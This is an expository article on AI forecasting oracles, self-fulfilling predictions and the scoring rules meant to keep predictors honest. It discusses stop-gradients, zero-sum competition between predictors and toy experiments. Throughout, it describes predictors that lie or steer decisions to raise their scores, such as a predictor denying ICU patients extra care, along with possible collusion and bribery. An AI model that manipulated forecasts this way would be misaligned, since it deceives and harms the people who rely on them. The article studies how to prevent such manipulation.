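A possible remedy borrows from decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. The oracle draws two predictions independently. People read one, and training rewards or penalises the other. Nobody reads the scored prediction, so it can't affect its score by changing the outcome.

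Developers can also remove the protection by accident. If they search over training settings and keep whichever gives the best total score on live forecasts, the search favours settings that produce influential forecasters, much as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Even when every update contains a stop-gradient, the finished model may pursue a different objective on new questions. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this and present their analysis as a theoretical model of the incentives that training creates.

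### The bank run

Accurate forecasts can still do great harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is exactly right at the fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, where the slopes of f are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. Because the slope at 60% is above 1, training moves forecasts away from that point. A forecast of 55% makes the true chance about 53.8%, so the next forecast is lower, and the forecasts eventually fall to 10%. A forecast of 65% makes the true chance about 66.0%, and the forecasts climb to 90%.

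Training therefore ends at 10% or 90%, depending on whether it starts below or above 60%. If the starting forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, there is a 40% chance that training ends at 90%, where the bank will probably fail because the newspaper published that forecast. The Brier score is the same at both ends, so the operators can't use it to detect the problem. An oracle that maximised its Brier score would do even more damage, since it would report 100% and make a run about 95% likely.

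A single probability usually has only a few fixed points, but a long written forecast could have very many, because any text that leads its readers to bring about what it describes is a fixed point. Some might describe events that nobody would have considered without the forecast. Whether an oracle finds these fixed points depends on how strongly they confirm themselves and how widely it searches. The method of generating text can also make finding them more likely. Beam search develops many candidate texts at once and drops the less probable ones. If a text contains both a forecast and an account of what followed, beam search may drop versions where the forecast fails because they look less coherent, leaving the self-fulfilling ones.

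Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored such worries in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction system. In a discussion of John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Demski described a person who often does whatever the system predicts. The first predictions make the person's behaviour slightly more regular. The system learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the system and the person carry out something like a search for self-fulfilling predictions, even though the learning algorithm itself isn't searching for them. Demski added that a system that could anticipate this process might do much of it internally before publishing anything.

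Treutlein and Hudson accept that a stop-gradient oracle may end up at a bad fixed point, but they argue that nothing selects that point to serve a goal. The result depends on where training starts and on the details of the procedure, which they consider safer than letting a powerful system pick the future that gives it the best score. Operators can also try to ensure that there is only one fixed point and that it is safe.

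This is an advantage over an oracle that maximises its score, but it protects people only if most of the fixed points that training can reach are harmless. In the bank example, an operator who knew f could start training at a low forecast, but, as Heitzig objects, the operator would then be choosing what happens to the bank. Treutlein and Hudson concede that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

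### Correct forecasts without a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient protects against influence only while the training method applies it. Boeken and colleagues look for questions and scores that would make a correct forecast the best choice even for an oracle that fully exploits its influence.

Boeken and colleagues first have the oracle make a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a shortage at each possible level of fuel sales. If the forecast affects the shortage only through sales, and nothing else drives both sales and shortages, the forecast makes no further difference once sales are known. They call such a forecast separating, and it always has a correct answer, even where an ordinary forecast has none. In their distancing example, the oracle can predict that many infections are certain without distancing and that distancing will prevent them, and both predictions stay true whatever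 officials do. They also prove that if we know only the causal diagram, only a separating forecast is guaranteed to have a correct answer.

Separating forecasts make retraining much easier. If every level of sales can occur whatever the oracle predicts, one round of training with enough data and a suitable model produces a correct forecast, without first publishing a series of wrong forecasts.

But separation doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant, guarantees that the correct conditional forecast is the best one to give. The forecast still affects which condition occurs, and some conditions are easier to predict than others. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, an oracle can send everyone to a more predictable road by forecasting a terrible jam on the first, without being penalized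 for the false warning.

Their alternative, divergence scoring, is the rule that penalises the oracle only for its error, which for the Brier score is (p − f(p))². They estimate it from n outcomes under the same forecast. If ȳ is the share of cases in which the event happened, the estimate is

(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for random variation in the sample. With two outcomes, the formula simplifies to (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), which can be negative in a single case but equals (f(p) − p)² on average if the outcomes are independent.

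Suppose two regions read the same fuel forecast and respond in the same way, but their shortages are independent. The expected penalty is now 0.04 for a forecast of 100% and zero for a forecast of 60%. An oracle that searches over every possible report, or learns by policy gradients, therefore has an incentive to report 60% even without a stop-gradient.

The two shortages need to be independent because, if drivers from one region fill up in the other, the average penalty also includes the covariance between the shortages, which the forecast might be able to change. Divergence scoring doesn't choose between fixed points either. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero, so any other preference the oracle has, however slight, could decide whether the bank survives.

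## Asking about each action and making predictors compete

A forecast usually changes the outcome by changing what somebody does. Hudson therefore asks predictors what would happen under each action the reader might take. The question then includes the reader's reaction, which is no longer a hidden way for the forecast to influence the outcome.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because a forecast of 90% brings the extra care and lowers the true figure to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves it at 90%. Retraining doesn't settle on a forecast either, since the forecasts keep crossing the threshold. A predictor that maximises its Brier score reports exactly 70%, the closest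 it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. Nine in ten of these patients then die, although extra care would have saved seven of those nine.

Conditional forecasts of a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it are both correct whatever the unit does. But the predictor can gain by lying, as it could with the two roads. If it is honest, the unit gives the extra care and the expected Brier score is −0.16. If it claims that 95% of patients die even with extra care, the unit withholds the care, so the claim is never tested and the expected score rises to −0.09.

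### The forecast nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, a decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.693. If the predictor instead says that action 1 has only a 20% chance but is honest about action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, and the expected score is −0.562. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by 0.131 and halves the chance of a good outcome.

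Switching to another symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't help. With two outcomes, the curve G for such a rule has the same height at 25% and 75%, and because it bends upwards, it is lower at 50%. Under any such rule, an honest forecast of 25% therefore earns more on average than an honest forecast of 50%. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule lets a decision maker who relies on a single predictor always take the best action. Hudson wants to keep the rule symmetric because an asymmetric one requires somebody to specify how good each outcome is, and people have great difficulty writing down their values in full.

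### Randomising, or paying for results

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, studied the same problem in markets where people bet on the results of possible decisions. Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers, A and B, and the market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert who thinks A's chance is 70% can profit from correcting the market's estimate only if the manager hires A, so the expert has a reason to understate B's chance.

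Their solution is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the score by that chance. If the decision maker takes the less attractive action 1% of the time, the predictor's score on those occasions is multiplied by 100. On average, the predictor receives the sum of its scores for all the actions, whichever one the decision maker favours. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the predictor now scores −1.26 if it is honest and −1.48 if it lies.

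A score can strictly reward every expert for honesty only if each action has some chance of being taken, however bad it looks. If two experts disagree only about an action that nobody ever takes, no outcome can show which of them is right. As the chance of any action approaches zero, the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit. Hudson points out that rare actions also require enormous amounts of training data. If a random number generator picks a catastrophic action, people may refuse to take it, and a predictor that expects them to refuse can again lie about that action.

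Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) took a different approach, in which an expert recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to how much the decision maker values the result. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. However, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), such a scheme can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action.

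Boeken and colleagues get more information from the expert by adding a small accuracy bonus for the action taken. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error). In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert then earns 0.65 on average by being honest and about 0.41 by telling the lie. The decision maker must know in advance that the actions differ in value by more than the largest possible bonus, and still has to put a value on the outcome. If the decision maker reports that value afterwards, a capable expert might try to influence the report with bribes or threats.

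### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's method needs at least two predictors. After the decision maker takes action a, predictor i receives

S_i = s(p_i,a, q_a) − average of s(p_j,a, q_a) over its rivals j

where s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, p_i,a is predictor i's forecast for that action, and q_a is the true probability. All the scores add up to zero. The decision maker uses the optimistic decision rule (ISA-max in the AAAI version of the paper), which judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave for it and takes the one that looks best.

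Suppose the liar in Othman and Sandholm's example faces an honest rival. The liar gives action 1 a 20% chance, but the rival gives it 50%, so the decision maker takes action 1 anyway. The liar's expected log score is −0.916. Subtracting the rival's −0.693 leaves −0.223, whereas an honest forecast would have earned 0. The liar can still force action 2 by giving it, say, a 60% chance, but is then scored on that forecast and expects −0.253.

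A predictor no longer gains by steering the choice toward an action whose outcome is easier to predict, because its rival's score rises too. For the same reason, it gains nothing by making the world harder to predict.

Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, and assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The proof starts by showing that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. A predictor can guarantee an expected score of at least zero by being honest about every action, because no rival can beat an honest forecast on average, whichever action the decision maker takes. Since the scores sum to zero, no predictor can have an expected score above zero either.

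Suppose some forecast makes an inferior action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an overrated action. Because the optimistic rule needs only one favourable forecast, at least one predictor can report honestly on that action without changing the decision. That predictor would beat any predictor that overrated the action and score above zero, which can't happen in equilibrium.

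Underrating the best action fails for a similar reason. A rival could forecast that action honestly, and since no other action looks better than the honest forecast, the decision maker would take the best action. The rival would then score above zero by beating the predictor that underrated it. So in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action, and all the predictors forecast its results honestly.

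The theorem guarantees less about the other actions. No predictor gains by lying about them, but none loses by it either, unless the lie is large. Suppose the true chance for action 2 is 25%, but both predictors say 1%. One of them could raise its forecast to 51%, get action 2 taken, and gain about 0.46, because 51% is much less wrong than 1% under the log score. In this example, the same move is profitable against any shared forecast below about 8%. Under the Brier score, even a shared forecast of 0% would be safe from it, because 0% is no worse than 50% when the truth is 25%.

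A decision maker who doesn't want to rely only on the most favourable forecast can average the forecasts of two predictors instead, provided the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. Averaging can fail in larger groups. If six predictors all give action 1 no chance, one of them can raise the average to at most 17% by changing its forecast, which isn't enough for the decision maker to take that action. Hudson shows that the result still holds if predictors can act in coalitions, or if the decision maker occasionally leaves a randomly chosen predictor out of the average.

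Among symmetric rules, the only ones that can achieve this are zero-sum rules, or zero-sum rules with an added term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident and that developers would have to build it in.

### Many actions, and actions nobody takes

Conditional forecasts remove the hidden influence only if the actions are specific enough. If a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, the predictor can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting that an expensive dish will disappoint. Asking about every dish at every restaurant would fix this, but the list could be very long.

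Hudson shows that the decision maker can find the best of n actions in about log₂ n comparisons, or ten for 1,024 actions. The decision maker splits the list in half, asks what would happen if the search continued in each half, keeps the better half and repeats. The last comparison is between single actions, so the main theorem applies to it. Reasoning backwards from that comparison shows that an honest forecast for any half is a forecast for the best action in it. A shortcut needs only one comparison. A predictor first guesses which action the decision maker will take, and the decision maker compares that action with all the others together. The guess can't be part of the zero-sum game.

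Some decision makers also want accurate forecasts for actions they don't take. For instance, developers who can carry out only one of an AI system's proposals might want to train the system on the predicted results of all of them. Under Hudson's disagreement-seeking rule, the decision maker takes an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one, so a predictor that lies about any action risks having that forecast tested. This makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, but even the slightest noise in the forecasts makes the choice of action essentially random.

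Partial randomisation is a more robust method, in which the decision maker randomises only among actions that look acceptable. Under mild conditions, the predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. One condition is that making an action look better never removes its chance of being taken. Another is that once an action is ruled out, it doesn't matter how bad it looks. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, partial randomisation never requires giving a catastrophic action any chance of being taken.

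### Zero-sum scoring without conditions

Hudson also applied zero-sum scoring to ordinary forecasts, where nobody lists the possible actions. One predictor publishes p, which makes the true probability f(p). A rival sees p and then makes a forecast of its own, which stays hidden until the outcome is known. The rival's best reply is f(p), so under the Brier score the first predictor expects

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)) + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = −(p − f(p))²

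The variance cancels, and the score reaches its maximum, zero, at a fixed point. The penalty is the same as in divergence scoring, but the rival makes it possible to score a forecast of a one-off fuel shortage, as long as the rival can accurately predict how the public will react.

The order of the forecasts matters. If all the predictors commit first and the operators then publish one forecast at random, a predictor may profit by moving the outcome away from its rivals' forecasts. Hudson proved that for any fixed point except equal probabilities for all outcomes, there is a continuous response function that makes honest agreement on that fixed point unstable.

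Even in the right order, the method does not favor a harmless fixed point over a disastrous one. It also does not help in the intensive care unit, where no fixed point exists. The error is still smallest at a forecast of 70%, so the patients still miss out on the extra care. Hudson regards this version as second best, though closer to how people use forecasts now.

### Training predictors to compete

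Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and was more likely to take actions with higher predicted value. To create a strong incentive to manipulate, Hudson let the training gradient flow through the forecast's effect on the decision.

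The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a copy that made identical predictions and that the training software treated as fixed. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy rose throughout training, both for the actions taken and across all eight actions. The ordinarily trained model became the most accurate about the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker to predictable ones, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. The decision maker's utility levelled off at the same point, but kept rising under zero-sum training.

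The manipulation reinforced itself. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more the model gained from keeping the decision maker away from that action, and the less training did to correct the forecast.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a model that already manipulated and compared the two zero-sum versions with a stop-gradient through the decision. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as the stop-gradient. This follows from the algebra, because identical forecasts always get equal scores, so a model gains nothing by changing the action and only the gradient towards accuracy remains. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the stop-gradient, and gave the decision maker higher utility. Hudson tentatively suggests that when two predictions differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes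 the action they disagree about, because taking it exposes the other's error.

The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors, or trained the model on historical data first. But the simulated decision maker chose at random, so the main experiments didn't test the theorem's central case, in which the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The models were also small and learned to manipulate only because the training gradient led them to it. Hudson treats the theory as the main result, since it concerns predictors that deliberately maximise their scores, and doubts that we can learn much about such predictors from experiments on current models.

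### Predictors that know different things

Competition can fail to remove the incentive to lie if some predictors don't know the truth. Suppose the informed predictor in Othman and Sandholm's example competes with a rival that predicts 50% for every action, and the decision maker averages their forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 50% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2, so the decision maker takes action 1 and both predictors score 0. If it instead predicts 20% for action 1, that average falls to 35% and the decision maker takes action 2. The informed predictor then expects to score −0.562 + 0.693 = 0.131. The rival's score is the same for every action, so subtracting it leaves the original incentive to lie unchanged.

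The optimistic rule would prevent that lie, but the rival's uninformed forecast of 50% would leave the two actions tied, so the decision maker might still pick the worse one.

Real predictors may have narrower blind spots. Treutlein and Hudson imagine two film recommenders that are equally good except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other recommender can gain by steering people towards *Pulp Fiction*. Treutlein and Hudson hope that training the two together will close such gaps, but nobody knows how small the gaps need to be.

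Private information causes a further problem, because the decision maker's choice of action reveals something about what the other predictors said. A predictor therefore does best by forecasting what will happen given that its rivals' reports led to this action, which may differ from what it believes beforehand. Hudson reported to the funding platform Manifund that a solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions. Hudson has also conjectured that predictors who repeatedly publish forecasts would converge on shared beliefs, as people with a common starting point do when they keep exchanging opinions. This is hard to establish because a predictor might mislead the others early to gain from their mistakes later. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have settled the question.

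Using two copies of one model avoids most of this, and dropout removes the need to train a second one. Hudson considers the private-information problem much less urgent for that reason, and notes that disagreement made no difference in the toy experiments. But dropout creates small random differences, which are a much weaker test than a rival with a lasting blind spot.

Copies also raise a problem from decision theory. Each copy has to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If it assumes the other will make the same forecast it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it predicts, so it has no incentive to be honest. Hudson considers preventing this reasoning an open problem.

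### Collusion and outside interests

Predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, since it is always zero, but they might still cooperate if training has given them some other goal. One reply is that gradient descent would penalise a predictor for passing up chances to beat its rival, so collusion could survive training only if it were rare. Treutlein and Hudson add that zero-sum scoring gives a model no reason to influence future questions, which makes long-term plans less likely to develop. The toy experiments don't test these arguments about what training tends to produce.

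A predictor that can also act could beat its rivals by changing the outcome. If they all expect Bob to win an election, it could forecast a victory for Alice and then bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson replies that a purely predictive model can't bribe anyone, but this doesn't cover a forecaster that can also send emails or make payments.

Zero-sum scoring also removes a predictor's stake in the decision only when the score creates that stake. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies experts who privately care which action the decision maker takes, a case that existing decision scoring rules don't address. Its contracts elicit both the expert's belief and the size of the private stake, but the decision maker has to pay extra for the information, and this cost distorts the final decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* likewise finds that randomising can't fix the incentives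 when the stake is intrinsic to the agent.

### One predictor for advice and another for outcomes

Oesterheld questioned whether competition was necessary. A decision maker could ask one predictor to recommend an action and reward it according to how good the outcome is. A second predictor would forecast the results of the recommended action and receive an ordinary proper score. This gives the first predictor a reason to give the best advice it can and the second a reason to forecast honestly, even if they know different things.

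Hudson replied that the first predictor's reward depends on the decision maker's utility, and that if people could specify their utility properly, they could train an AI to maximise it. Oesterheld answered that nobody has to write down a utility function in advance, because the decision maker only needs to rate the one outcome that happens. Zero-sum scoring requires the decision maker to compare whole probability distributions, which can be enormous. This may give predictors more chances to make a bad option look good.

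Hudson still thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the possible consequences than for a system to optimise a rating. Oesterheld pointed out that a single predictor rewarded according to results could also show its forecasts for every action and let a person choose.

After talking to Treutlein, Oesterheld found one clear advantage of competition. Paying for results works only for someone who wants to maximise expected utility, while zero-sum scoring also works for other consistent preferences, such as rejecting any action with more than a 1% chance of disaster, however large the benefits. Oesterheld didn't consider this advantage very important, since maximising expected utility seemed a much more plausible aim.
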